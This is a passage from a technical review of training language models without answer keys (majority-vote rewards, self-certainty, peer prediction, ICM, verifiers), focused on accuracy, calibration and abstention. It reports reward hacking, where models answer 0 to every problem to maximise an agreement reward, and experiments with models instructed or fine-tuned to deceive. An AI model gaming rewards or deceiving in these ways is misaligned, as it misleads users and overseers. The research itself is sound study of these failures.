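When six of the eight answers agree, training makes those six more likely and the other two less likely. If seven agree in the next round, the one that differs gets an even larger penalty. This stops only when all eight agree, because every reward then equals the average. Nothing in the formulas depends on the correct answer, so the same thing happens when the six are wrong. Training on other questions can change which answer is most common, and so can chance when two are close, but the reward always favours whichever answer is currently most common. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale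 LLM Training?*, a 2026 analysis of such rewards, describes the long-run effect as sharpening the model's initial distribution of answers.

Rewarding agreement can raise accuracy while destroying the signal used to decide when to abstain. Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It gives the right answer 80% of the time on 70 of them. On the other 30, it gives the same wrong answer 50% of the time and the right one 10% of the time. Overall, a single answer is right 59% of the time. A developer who releases the majority answer only when its share exceeds τ = 0.75 would release 70 answers, all of them right, and score 70 × 0.25 = 17.5 points.

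Now suppose training makes the model always give what had been its most common answer. Single-answer accuracy rises to 70%, but the share is 100% on every question, so the developer's rule releases all 100 answers. Thirty of them are wrong, and the score falls to 17.5 − 30 × 0.75 = −5. A study that reported only accuracy would record an 11-percentage-point improvement.

The reward also discourages explicit abstention. "I don't know" contains no final answer to extract, so it earns 0, as a wrong answer does under plain accuracy. If four of eight replies agree, two disagree and two abstain, the four that agree get +1 each and the other four, including the abstentions, get −1 each. Counting "I don't know" as an answer would instead reward a model for abstaining on everything, because its replies would all agree.

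### Rewarding certainty directly

Intuitor, which Zhao, Kang and colleagues (2025) introduced in *Learning to Reason without External Rewards*, needs no vote. It rewards *self-certainty*, a measure of how far the model's predictions for each next token are from treating all tokens as equally likely. For a vocabulary of *V* tokens with probabilities *p*ⱼ, the self-certainty at one position is

−(1/*V*) Σ ln(*V* *p*ⱼ),

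and a solution's reward is the average over its positions. With a vocabulary of two tokens, probabilities of 50% and 50% would give 0, 90% and 10% would give 0.51, and 99% and 1% would give 1.61. GRPO then trains on these rewards as usual.

Zhao and colleagues used Intuitor to train Qwen2.5-3B on 7,500 mathematics problems, which raised its accuracy on MATH-500 from 54.4% to 61.2%. Training with either an answer key or majority votes raised it to 63.6%. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, Intuitor raised accuracy from 9.3% to 15.3%, while the other two methods slightly lowered it. These results again cover accuracy, not calibration.

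Intuitor doesn't compare final answers, so two solutions with different answers can both earn a high reward if the model generates each with high certainty. This most directly undermines token probability as a signal, which BASC used as a starting point for its confidence scores. Once training has rewarded a model for sharper predictions, a sharp prediction is weaker evidence of knowledge. *Learning to Reason with Selective Internal Feedback*, a 2026 paper, also questions whether raising average self-certainty keeps improving reasoning, and proposes using self-certainty more selectively.

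### Early gains and later collapse

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, used majority-vote rewards in longer training on larger problem sets. On two of three sets, Qwen2.5-Math-7B reached about the same accuracy on separate competition problems as it did when trained with an answer key. On the third set, DAPO, which contains about 17,000 harder problems, accuracy at first rose as quickly as with an answer key, peaked after 400 to 600 training steps, and then collapsed. The reward jumped at the same time, because the model had begun to write almost random text followed by nearly the same final answer to every problem.

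A model can earn the maximum reward for agreement by giving every question the same answer, without solving any of them. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025) warned in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* that a model could exploit a majority vote by answering 0 to every mathematics problem. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) reports an actual case. After 846 steps of training on science questions, Qwen2.5-3B correctly worked out that a solution needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gave 0 as its final answer. It did the same with a problem about a spinning wheel, and both answers earned the full reward.

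A developer with even a few labelled questions would notice a collapse like this. A less visible failure occurred when Shafayat and colleagues trained the model on only the 30 AIME problems from 2024. Accuracy stayed high, but on nearly every problem the model came to give the same answer each time it was sampled. The researchers did not measure calibration, but the formulas predict this convergence. When agreement is close to 100% on nearly every problem, it can no longer be used to separate right answers from wrong ones.

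The loss of variety can also spread to questions outside the training set. Yan, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *What If Consensus Lies?*, trained Qwen2.5-3B with TTRL on 2025 AIME problems and tested it on AMC, another mathematics competition. Single-answer accuracy rose from 23.2% to 27.3%, but the share of problems with at least one right answer among 16 attempts fell from 67.5% to 54.2%, so the model no longer found some solutions it could find before.

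### How wrong votes can still help

If the reward only strengthened the model's most common answer to each question, a trained model could not do better than its original majority vote, yet TTRL's models did. In *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) explain this by how questions affect one another during training. Each training step adds up the changes computed from a batch of questions and applies the total to one shared set of weights. In their measurements, a question's own contribution accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question.

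A single wrong vote therefore does little harm, and many wrong votes do serious harm only if they push in the same direction. As a simplified example, suppose each of 100 questions contributes one unit of change in a useful direction, and 30 wrong votes each add an error three units long. If the errors point in unrelated directions, they mostly cancel, and their combined length is about 3 × √30 ≈ 16 units, compared with 100 units of useful change. If they all point the same way, their combined length is 90 units.

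In five models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, Wilson and colleagues compared the updates from majority votes with those from an answer key. After they corrected for sampling noise, the two updates pointed in the same direction, within measurement error. In one batch, the majority answer was wrong on 76 questions, but the majority-vote update still increased expected accuracy on 82% of them.

They also deliberately corrupted the answer-key rewards. Reversing 20% of the rewards at random left the direction intact, with a cosine of about 1 (where 1 means identical). Reversing the same share by a single rule that favoured short wrong solutions over long right ones reduced the cosine to 0.29. Intuitor's reward scored 0.90 on the same responses, because it favours one kind of solution on every question.

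The result is about the direction of single updates, and full training runs rewarded by votes and by an answer key still diverged. After 20 steps on Qwen3-4B-Base, majority-vote accuracy on MATH-500 had risen from 74.7% to 77.2% with votes and to 84.5% with an answer key. Wilson and colleagues did not measure calibration either, but they tracked the gap between the average share of answers matching the majority and the average accuracy. With votes, the gap grew from 9 to 15 percentage points, even though the run was short and did not collapse. With the answer key, it stayed at 9 to 10 points.

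Wilson and colleagues expect votes to fail where errors are shared, as with common misconceptions, or where training returns to the same questions until the errors accumulate. TTRL goes through the AIME set 80 times, which may explain why the two lines of evidence differ. Early in training, questions teach the model skills that help on many others, and scattered errors cancel. Once the model has learned most of those skills, the reward for agreeing may be most of the remaining training signal. The 20-step runs are too short to test this.

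### Giving weak majorities less influence

*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) separates two reasons a majority can be wrong. First, a small sample may favour an answer that the model gives less often than another, which more samples would fix. Second, the model's most common answer may itself be wrong, which in general nobody can detect without outside information. Repairs that use only the model's own answers can help with the first problem and with votes that are visibly weak, but not with a strong majority for a wrong answer.

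Shafayat and colleagues tested several simple fixes and found that a labelled set of 1% of the DAPO problems was enough to stop training near its peak. Training also stayed stable when the votes came from a fixed copy of the original model, or when they used only the third of the problems with the strongest agreement. But votes from a fixed copy still reward the original model's most common answer on each question, so they prevent the model from drifting towards giving the same answer to every question without removing the pressure to converge.

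Yu, Su and colleagues (2025) go further in *RESTRAIN*, which changes the reward in three ways:

- Every distinct answer counts as a possible label, with a weight that increases with its share of the votes.
- If fewer than 3 of 16 answers agree, all 16 get a penalty.
- Questions on which a frozen copy of the original model disagrees with itself have less influence throughout training.

Yu and colleagues' method raised Qwen3-4B-Base's average accuracy over six benchmarks from 38.0% to 51.0%, compared with 42.2% for TTRL and 51.4% for training with an answer key. Without the weighting of answers, training collapsed and accuracy was 37.5%, just below that of the untrained model. Without the penalty, accuracy was 42.1%. Results were sensitive to the size of the penalty and to when it applied, and Yu and colleagues needed reference answers to see which settings worked best.

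The penalty does not teach the model to abstain, although it resembles abstention. It makes the sampled answers less likely without rewarding "I don't know", so the model learns to try something else. Strong agreement on a wrong answer escapes the penalty and also gets a high weight from the frozen copy.

### A training procedure that abstains

Yan and colleagues address a weakness visible in the first row of the reward table. When only three of eight answers agree, each of the three gets +1.29, more than twice what each gets when six agree. GRPO therefore reinforces each agreeing solution most strongly when the evidence for the shared answer is weakest.

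The SCRL method treats the leading answer as correct only if it has at least 37.5% of the votes and leads the runner-up by more than 12.5 percentage points. With 32 answers, a 12–7 lead qualifies but 12–8 does not. If no answer qualifies, SCRL rewards none of them. The training procedure thus abstains, applying a rule like Chow's to the labels it gives the model. The model can still learn from such a question, because SCRL penalises answers that are both rare (under 12.5% of the votes) and generated with above-average uncertainty.

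With 32 answers per question, SCRL raised Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy on the 2025 AIME problems to 8.4%, compared with 2.6% for TTRL and 1.9% without training. Accuracy fell to 3.9% without the selective rule and to 1.2% without the penalties. The competition has only 30 problems, so these differences amount to a problem or two. SCRL also lost less variety than TTRL. In the AMC test described above, the model trained with SCRL found at least one right answer in 16 attempts on 60.2% of problems, compared with 54.2% for TTRL and 67.5% for the untrained model.

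The rule can abstain too often when a right answer can be written in several ways. On Minerva, a set of mathematical physics problems, Qwen2.5-3B scored 29.5% with SCRL and 31.6% with TTRL. Yan and colleagues suggest that differences in rounding and notation split the votes for the right answer. The rule also doesn't filter out confident errors, because a wrong answer with 80% of the votes passes. Abstention happens only during training, so the finished model still answers every question, and Yan and colleagues did not test whether its agreement was calibrated.

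### Buying a few true labels

An expert who can grade some questions provides the outside information that votes lack. *When Self-Belief Misleads* (Wang, Lu et al., 2026) found that majority answers became steadily less accurate before training collapsed, and that leaving out the wrong ones kept training stable. The paper's method, CARE, obtains true labels for 20% of the training questions. One small classifier predicts which majority answers are reliable, and CARE keeps those as labels. A second predicts which questions would change training most if they had true labels, and CARE obtains labels for those. It drops all other questions.

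The change is the distance between the GRPO values computed with the majority answer as the label and those computed with the true answer. Suppose six of eight answers are the same wrong answer. If the other two are right, switching to the true label reverses the sign of every value, and the distance is √(6 × 1.15² + 2 × 3.46²) ≈ 5.7. If the other two are also wrong, the true label sets all eight values to 0, and the distance is about 2.8. If all eight answers are identical and wrong, the values are 0 with either label, so the distance is 0.

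Under CARE, there is therefore no reason to buy a label for a unanimous error. This makes sense for raising accuracy, since GRPO can't learn from a group with equal rewards. But to train abstention, a developer most needs experts to find these consistent errors. The developer would also need labels for a random sample to estimate how often agreement is right, because CARE chooses questions on which it expects the majority to be wrong.

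The table compares the three repairs with TTRL by average accuracy. The rows use different benchmarks, so comparisons make sense only within a row.

| Repair and model | Untrained | TTRL | Repair | Full answer key |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| RESTRAIN, Qwen3-4B-Base | 38.0% | 42.2% | 51.0% | 51.4% |
| SCRL, Qwen2.5-3B | 23.6% | 33.1% | 34.7% | – |
| CARE, Qwen3-4B-Base | 14.7% | 32.0% | 37.1% | 41.1% |

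The gains over the untrained models are hard to interpret. On MATH-500, the untrained Qwen3-4B-Base scored 68.0% in the RESTRAIN experiments but only 31.2% in the CARE experiments. Differences in prompts or answer extraction probably explain much of this gap, so some of the improvement may come from learning the expected answer format. Wilson and colleagues also note that Qwen models can improve even with rewards unrelated to correctness. Comparisons between a repair and TTRL are more informative because both start from the same model.

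None of the three repairs was tested for its effect on calibration. A developer who wants both higher accuracy and a usable signal could keep the original model and check how often its samples match the trained model's answer. That would preserve the original signal, including its consistent errors, though none of these studies tried it. *Test-time Calibration Learning for Large Language Model Reasoning*, from October 2026, targets calibration more directly. It uses unlabelled test questions to adapt the model's confidence and measures success by calibration error.

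Another option is to check the votes against something other than the model's opinion. *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, also from 2026, uses external tools, and a method called JURY-RL uses a formal proof checker. Both work only when a machine can check the answer.

### Answers with nothing to vote on

Majority voting works in these experiments because a program can tell whether two final answers match. Long answers almost never match word for word, so a developer would have to group them by meaning, as semantic entropy does. Zhang and colleagues describe a method called EMPO that bases its reward on such groups.

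Rewarding a model for agreement in meaning, rather than only measuring it, can encourage vague answers. In the earlier example of legal memos that all recommend a settlement for different reasons, comparing only the recommendations would give every memo the same reward, so the model would learn nothing about its reasoning. If the grouping also compares the reasons, the model can get a higher reward by giving vague ones. "The outcome will depend on the facts" is easy to repeat and rarely false, but useless to a client. Voting on separate claims would penalise true details that few samples mention, and on an open research problem such a detail may be the most valuable part of the answer.

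Intuitor does no grouping, since it can score any text. After Qwen2.5-3B was trained on mathematics with Intuitor, its score on AlpacaEval, a test of how well models follow general instructions, rose from 3.7 to 7.1. But another language model graded the test by choosing between two replies, so the higher score shows only that it chose the trained model's replies more often. It doesn't show that those replies contained fewer false claims or that the trained model was more certain of the true ones.

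## Scoring answers by how well they predict other answers

*Peer prediction* rewards an answer for the information it gives about other answers, whereas majority voting rewards it for matching them. Economists and computer scientists developed peer prediction to get honest reports from crowds whose work nobody could check. In *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026) applied it to language models, where it can score answers of any length.

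### How the score works

Several models, the participants, answer the same question. In each round, one of them is the *source*, whose answer receives a score, and another is the *target*. A separate model, called the *expert* although it can be quite weak, predicts the target's answer twice, once from the question alone and once after reading the source's answer. The source's score is

ln P(target's answer | source's answer) − ln P(target's answer),

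where both probabilities are the expert's. If the expert gave the target's actual answer a probability of 20% beforehand and 40% afterwards, the source earns ln 2 ≈ 0.69. If the probability fell from 20% to 10%, the source loses 0.69. The participants take turns in both roles, and each one's final score is its average as a source.

A talk by Qiu and colleagues illustrates the idea with a puzzle that asks how many times a circle of radius 1 turns as it rolls once around the outside of a circle of radius 3. The correct answer is 4, but 3 is tempting. Someone who knows why it is 4 can often guess that other people will say 3, while someone who says 3 has no reason to expect a 4. An informed answer therefore helps predict uninformed ones more than the reverse. In the experiments, the expert also saw both participants' answers to three earlier questions, so it could learn how their answers tend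 to relate.

### When honesty pays

Honest reporting is provably an equilibrium under this method if all participants and experts share the same *prior*, meaning the same beliefs about how the participants' private answers are related. If everyone else reports honestly, no participant can expect to gain by reporting something other than their private answer, because changing an answer can remove information about the other answers but cannot add any.

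There are also useless equilibria. If all participants give the same stock reply to every question, the expert learns nothing from any reply, everyone scores 0, and no single participant gains by changing. The theorem guarantees only that no equilibrium gives a higher score than honesty.

Qiu and colleagues call the assumption of a shared prior unrealistic and prove a second theorem without it. If the participants and experts are a large, representative sample from a population whose beliefs differ by a limited amount, lying gains at most a small amount. The required sample can be very large. Suppose there are four possible answers, one answer changes the probability of another by a factor of at most 2.7, and two models' probabilities for the same answer also differ by at most that factor. To keep the gain from lying below 0.1 with 95% probability, their formula requires about 1,500 participants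 and as many experts. The main training experiment used four participants and one expert. The theorem doesn't show that such a small pool will work, though it may, because such bounds are often loose.

Neither theorem covers collusion. "Honest" means only that a participant reports what it believes, so a model that reports a falsehood it believes counts as honest.

### Tests with deceptive and ordinary models

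Qiu and colleagues collected 37,079 questions in 85 domains and used the reference answers only to measure accuracy. They first fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy, and then tried to restore it without labels. Four copies of the original model answered each question, and one of them was told to deceive. The expert was a SmolLM model with 135 million parameters, about a sixtieth of the participants' size. The researchers built 120,000 pairs from the highest- and lowest-scoring answers and trained the fine-tuned model to prefer the higher-scoring answer in each pair. The model regained most of its lost accuracy. It regained less when the same SmolLM model, or a model with 7 billion parameters, graded the answers directly.

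The same training had little effect on ordinary models. This makes sense because three of the four participants were honest, so the score mainly had to separate deliberate falsehoods from sincere attempts, and the damaged model already had the knowledge it needed. Abstention requires the harder task of separating sincere right answers from sincere wrong ones.

Surprisingly, peer prediction got better at detecting deception as the participants grew larger relative to the expert, and it still worked when they were more than 100 times its size. A judge model, which rates each answer, did worse than random guessing when the deceptive models were 5 to 20 times its size. Qiu and colleagues suggest that a weak expert can't solve the question itself, so it relies more on the source's answer, and a misleading one harms its forecast more.

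The outcome also depends on how many peers are deceptive. With a 7-billion-parameter expert and four participants, honest answers scored higher when one participant was deceptive, but deceptive answers scored higher when two or three were. With a much smaller expert, honest answers still scored higher when two participants were deceptive, and results were mixed when three were.

For abstention, the most relevant test is how well the score correlates with the correctness of individual answers. The table shows this correlation for four models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters.

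| Size of expert or judge | Peer prediction | Judge model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.135B | 0.10 | 0.04 |
| 0.5B | 0.19 | −0.02 |
| 1B | 0.05 | 0.12 |
| 3B | −0.04 | 0.19 |
| 7B | −0.16 | 0.24 |

Qiu and colleagues point out that even a good score has a low correlation with a right-or-wrong outcome, but this only partly explains peer prediction's low correlations. If half the answers are right and the scores follow a bell curve, a score that separated right from wrong answers perfectly would have a correlation of about 0.80. Under similar assumptions, peer prediction's best correlation, 0.19, corresponds to an AUROC of roughly 0.61, which is weaker than most of the agreement measures described earlier. With the largest experts, the correlation has the wrong sign, and a developer would not know this without an answer key.

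The correlation between average scores and accuracy also varied by subject. It was 0.80 across categories of mathematics questions, 0.02 across those in the humanities, and −0.56 across those in general knowledge.

*Peer-Predictive Self-Training for Language Model Reasoning* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar score to train ordinary small models. Three models answer in turn, each seeing the earlier answers, and the last answer serves as the reference. Each earlier answer gets a score for how much it raises the probability of the reference. After training on unlabelled questions from three mathematics sets, the models' average accuracy on those sets rose by 2.2 to 4.3 percentage points.

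It is unclear how much the score contributed. Feng and colleagues describe low-scoring answers as receiving larger corrections, but their formula trains each model to make its own answer more likely, with a larger step when the score is low. Taken literally, the formula most strongly reinforces the answers that fit the reference worst. They report better results than with ordinary self-training, so the improvement may come from exchanging answers. They did not study abstention.

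### What the score does to abstention

Qiu and colleagues did not test abstention either. They filtered caveats out of the generated answers so that the answers would contain no admissions of deception. The analysis below is derived from their formula and is not one of their findings.

Take a question with two possible answers, A and B. Before reading the source's answer, the expert thinks the target is equally likely to give either. After reading it, the expert gives 80% to the source's answer and 20% to the other. A source that matches the target earns ln(0.8/0.5) ≈ 0.47, and one that doesn't earns ln(0.2/0.5) ≈ −0.92. Suppose that "I don't know" leaves the forecast at 50/50 and so earns 0. If the source has a probability *m* of matching the target, answering earns on average

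0.47*m* − 0.92(1 − *m*),

which is positive only when *m* is above about 0.66.

This looks like Chow's rule with τ = 0.66, but *m* is the chance of agreeing with a peer, not the chance of being right. The threshold also depends on the expert's forecast instead of the stakes. If the source's answer moved the forecast only to 60/40, the threshold would be 55%, and at 90/10 it would be 73%. A developer could raise the threshold by adding a bonus for abstaining, and in the 80/20 case a bonus of 0.2 would raise it to about 81%, but it would still be a threshold on agreement.

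How often agreeing with the target means being right depends on the target. If the target is right 80% of the time and its errors are independent of the source's, answering scores higher on average than abstaining when the source has more than about a 77% chance of being right. If the target is right only 60% of the time, even a source that is certain of the truth will match it only 60% of the time, so abstaining scores higher on average. If the target repeats a common misconception 90% of the time, the true answer scores −0.78 on average, "I don't know" scores 0, and the misconception scores +0.33.

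The theorem assumes that the expert knows how the answers are related, so these losses don't contradict it. An expert that knew about the misconception would not move its forecast to 80/20 after reading the true answer. With such an expert, an honest answer never loses points on average, so abstaining never scores higher on average than answering honestly.

In the example, abstaining scores better than answering only when the source has evidence the expert lacks that the question is unusually hard. Even then, the source could score higher by answering and stating its confidence. Suppose it has a 60% chance of matching the target. A bare answer moves the expert's forecast to 80/20 and scores −0.08 on average. If the source also reports 60% confidence, and the expert moves to 60/40 instead, the same answer scores +0.02, slightly more than abstaining. Peer prediction therefore tends to reward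 a hedged answer more than abstaining.

"I don't know" may also change the forecast, because it suggests that the target will abstain too. If the expert's probability of abstention rises from 20% to 60% and the target does abstain, the source earns ln 3 ≈ 1.10. This would teach models to abstain on questions their peers decline. That is useful if those are the hard questions, but the same scoring would also reward a shared habit of declining every medical question.

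### Errors that models share

Using another model as the peer helps most when the two models make different mistakes, but models often make the same ones. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions. On questions that several models failed, those models chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3% of questions, less than the best single model's 90.5%, although at least one model was right on 98.4%.

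*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models shared more of their errors. Models from different companies can also make the same errors. A Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, though the paper found no public statement of a link between them.

Models' errors are also correlated outside multiple choice. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) examined rough numerical estimates. The correlation of errors between pairs of models averaged 0.83, or about 0.65 with measures less sensitive to extreme values, and it was not clearly higher within a model family. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among people. An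 upset makes every sensible forecast wrong in the same direction, so some correlation is unavoidable in forecasting, but that applies to people too.

Shared training text is one likely cause. Denisov-Blanch, Kazdan and colleagues (2026), in *Consensus is Not Verification*, looked for other causes by showing models strings of random characters and asking them to choose A, B, C or D. No answer was correct, yet agreement between some pairs of models reached 0.35 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The researchers also found that models were much better at predicting what other models would say than at predicting whether an answer was right. A model trained on peer prediction could exploit that ability.

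In their main tests, five open models answered yes-or-no questions about facts, common sense, expert subjects and future events. No method of combining the answers consistently beat a single answer. Liu similarly found in *Bayesian Truth Serum for LLMs?* that a related method, which also asks each model to predict the others' answers, was about a point less accurate than a majority vote.

*LLMs as a Jury* (2026) reports more favourable results. Agreement across models was better at picking right answers than agreement within one model, by 20 percentage points on AIME 2024 problems and 6.6 on GPQA. The type of question may explain much of the difference. Denisov-Blanch and colleagues call yes-or-no questions the most favourable setting for voting, but any two models that get such a question wrong automatically agree. Wrong answers to a competition problem can differ, so agreement there is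 stronger evidence that the answer is right.

The 87% figure is compatible with the finding by Tan and colleagues that one model shared only 9.6% of another's consistent errors. The 87% covers only failures, whereas the 9.6% also includes questions that the second model answered correctly. A second model can therefore still catch many errors by disagreeing, but its agreement is much weaker evidence that an answer is correct, especially if it is a strong model trained on similar text.

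Denisov-Blanch and colleagues suggest, but did not test, using predicted consensus as a warning sign that a question needs a search, a tool or a human. Models also agree on easy questions, so abstaining whenever they agree would discard many of the best answers.

### Searching for labels that predict one another

The same idea can work within one model. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) introduced Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), which labels claims, such as proposed answers to questions, as true or false without an answer key. ICM searches for a set of labels in which the model can predict each label from the others, on the theory that such labels reflect a single concept the model already has, such as mathematical correctness.

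For claims *x*ᵢ with labels *y*ᵢ, the objective is

*U* = α Σ ln P(*y*ᵢ | *x*ᵢ, all the other labelled claims) − *I*,

where *I* counts contradictions, such as two different answers to one problem both labelled true, and α sets the balance between the terms. Trying every combination of labels would take too long, so ICM searches step by step:

1. Give random labels to a few claims, usually eight, and fix any contradictions.
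2. Pick another claim, or one that already has a label, and give it the label the model finds likeliest in view of the others.
3. If this creates a contradiction, try the consistent alternatives and keep the one with the highest *U*.
4. Keep the change if *U* rises. If *U* falls, keep it only with a probability that shrinks with the size of the fall and as the search goes on.

The separate repair step matters because the objective penalizes contradictions only lightly. Wen and colleagues start with α = 50. At that value, one contradictory pair lowers the score by 2 points, since the sum counts it in both orders, while raising the probability of a single label from 90% to 94% adds 50 × ln(0.94/0.90) ≈ 2.2 points.

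Developers can then fine-tune the model on the labels. The table shows accuracy on new claims for Llama 3.1 models, with 8 billion parameters for GSM8K and 70 billion for the others. On Alpaca, the task is to decide which of two replies is more helpful and harmless, and the last column uses ordinary human labels.

| Task | Untrained | ICM labels | GPT-4o labels | Reference or human labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
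| GSM8K | about 48% | 77.0% | 75.1% | 78.1% |
| TruthfulQA | about 60% | 90.9% | 81.9% | 92.0% |
| Alpaca | about 50% | 68.0% | 65.2% | 65.5% |

Wen and colleagues also used ICM to train a reward model, which scored the replies of an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet during reinforcement learning. On average, the assistant did as well as one trained with human labels. It did better on chat and safety but worse on mathematics and coding.

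Wen and colleagues show that ICM can find only concepts that are already *salient*, or prominent, in the model. When they tested it on a made-up preference for poems that mention the sun, it did no better than guessing, because nothing in the model's concept of a good poem involves the sun. They also could not rule out that Llama had seen some of the test data in training, although they give several reasons to doubt that this explains the results.

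### Later tests of the method

Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues (2026) found in *Eliciting Base Models with Simple Unsupervised Techniques* that much simpler methods came close to ICM's reported results. One was to show the model its own earlier predictions as examples and let it predict again. The researchers also had trouble reproducing ICM with the published code and settings. On Alpaca, ICM's labels reached about 75% accuracy and then fell to about 46% before the search had finished 256 examples, and a developer without an answer key would not know when to stop the search.

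The TruthfulQA result is doubtful for another reason. Shrivastava and colleagues explain that the consistency rule grouped responses that shared a reference label. If one response in a group was obviously false, the rule forced the rest to be labeled false too. The search thus had indirect access to the answer key, which may account for some of the 90.9%.

*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested label-free methods on harder data, replacing ICM with repeated prediction, which needs less compute. When prompts for mathematics problems said that a character agreed with one of the solutions, most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy. Nearly all the methods labelled politicians' statements by their political leaning, even when the prompt asked whether the statements were true. Labels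 can therefore predict one another very well even when they track something other than truth.

### Whether a label could be "unknown"

ICM's formula allows any set of labels, so a developer could add "unknown" to "true" and "false". But labelling every claim "unknown" would then score higher than labelling the claims sensibly. Suppose there are 100 claims and the model gives each sensible label a probability of 90%, given the others. The sum of the logarithms is 100 × ln 0.9 ≈ −10.5. If every claim is labelled "unknown", the model will quickly learn the pattern and might give each label 99%, which raises the sum to about −1.0. The consistency check would not prevent this, because two "unknown" claims cannot contradict each other. The risk is realistic, because when Wen and colleagues removed the check on Alpaca, the search almost always ended with one label for everything.

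Limiting the share of "unknown" labels would stop the collapse, but it would only set the coverage in advance. The label could also end up corresponding to whatever feature best divides the claims, such as a speculative tone.

A developer could instead keep two labels and abstain when their probabilities are close. Canavan and colleagues tested something similar by mixing mathematics solutions with political value judgments, which have no agreed truth. A good method would give strong scores to the mathematics and middling ones to the politics. The researchers measured how much of the variation in scores came from the mathematics. A result of 50% would mean that both kinds of claim received equally strong scores. Every method that used no labels for the task stayed below 60%, including some that judged the mathematics well.

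Only the comparison methods, which had reference labels, received training examples that marked the political claims as indeterminate. A developer could supply a few such examples by hand, but someone would have to decide which claims count as unknown, and the model would not always be wrong about claims that nobody can settle.

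## Verifier models that judge answers nobody can look up

A *verifier* is a model or program that judges a proposed answer without access to a reference answer. It examines the answer itself, unlike peer prediction, which compares answers with one another. Developers hope this will work because checking is often easier than solving. Finding two whole numbers above 1 whose product is 8,633 takes some searching, but anyone can confirm in a minute that 89 × 97 works. Answers to research questions are rarely this easy to check. Before accepting a long proof, for example, a verifier has to make sure that every step is valid.

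The simplest way to turn verdicts into abstention is to release the answers that pass and reply "I don't know" to the other questions. *Precision* is the share of passed answers that are right, so the selective risk is 1 minus the precision. *Recall* is the share of right answers that pass. If a developer knows only that an answer passed, *p* equals the precision, and releasing the answer is worthwhile only when the precision exceeds τ. A developer can also use the verdict as a training reward, giving a passed answer the points it would have earned for matching the answer key.

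### Stand-in questions for unsolved ones

In *UQ*, Nie, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested verifiers on 500 unsolved questions from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. They started with about 3 million unanswered questions. Filtering by age, views and votes left 33,916. Language models then removed those that seemed easy, unclear or subjective, which left 7,685, and people chose the final 500 from these. Most are about mathematics and science, but some are requests for the title of a half-remembered novel.

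Researchers can't measure a verifier's accuracy on unsolved questions, so Nie and colleagues compared verifiers on a *surrogate dataset* of 500 questions from Humanity's Last Exam. They hid the reference answers from the verifiers and used them only to grade the verdicts. OpenAI's o3 answered 20% of the questions correctly, but its verdicts on other models' answers were correct 65% of the time. Verifiers performed similarly on 30 answered Stack Exchange questions that met the same selection criteria as the unsolved ones.

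The 65% accuracy is weak evidence that checking is easier, because accuracy is a poor measure when most answers are wrong. Precision and recall are more informative. In the main comparison of verifiers, only 65 of the 500 answers were right, so rejecting every answer would have been 87% accurate, slightly better than the best verifier's 85.4%.

The best verifiers were pipelines of three checks:

1. *Cycle consistency*: a model reads only the answer, works out what question it would answer, and compares that with the real question.
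2. *Facts and logic*: a model looks for factual errors, wrong arithmetic and invalid steps.
3. *Correctness*: a model judges whether the answer is accurate and complete.

In the standard version, each check runs three times, and an answer moves on only if all three verdicts are positive.

| Verifier | Precision | Recall |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, simple prompt | 13.3% | 90.8% |
| o3, simple prompt | 20.7% | 78.5% |
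| o3 pipeline, each check run three times | 31.0% | 34.4% |
| o3 pipeline, each check run five times | 26.2% | 25.4% |
| o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro pipelines, both must pass | 40.0% | 24.6% |

With the simple prompt, a pass from Claude was almost no evidence that an answer was right, since 13% of all the answers were right anyway. Making the checks stricter did not reliably help either. Running each check five times instead of three lowered both precision and recall.

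With simple prompts, models also favoured their own answers and those of other models from the same company. Gemini overrated its own answers more than those of other models, OpenAI's models overrated one another's answers, and Claude overrated answers from all the models. The o3 pipeline removed most of this bias. Self-preference is a problem for abstention because the most convenient verifier is usually the model that wrote the answer, and it may accept its own mistakes as correct.

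### What a pass is worth when right answers are rare

The best verifier passed 40 of the 500 answers, and 16 of those were right. At τ = 0.5, releasing an answer with a 40% chance of being right scores 0.4 − 0.5 = −0.1 on average, so releasing all 40 would lose 4 points. A calibrated system given only the verdicts would therefore still abstain on every question. The verdicts could still save experts time. Experts who read only the passed answers would read 2.5 for each right one, instead of nearly 8 without the filter, but they would miss 49 of the 65 right answers.

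The 40% also depends on how often the answering model is right. This verifier passed 24.6% of right answers and 5.5% of wrong ones. If a share *s* of all answers is right, its precision is

0.246*s* / (0.246*s* + 0.055(1 − *s*)).

The table applies this formula to 1,000 answers, assuming that the two pass rates stay the same.

| Share right before checking | Right answers passed | Wrong answers passed | Precision | Average score at τ = 0.5 |
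| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 123 | 28 | 82% | +0.32 |
| 13% | 32 | 48 | 40% | −0.10 |
| 5% | 12 | 52 | 19% | −0.31 |
| 1% | 2 | 55 | 4% | −0.46 |

As questions get harder, the number of right answers the verifier accepts shrinks towards zero, while the number of wrong answers it accepts barely changes. Precision measured on surrogate questions therefore doesn't carry over to harder ones, even if the verifier works equally well on both.

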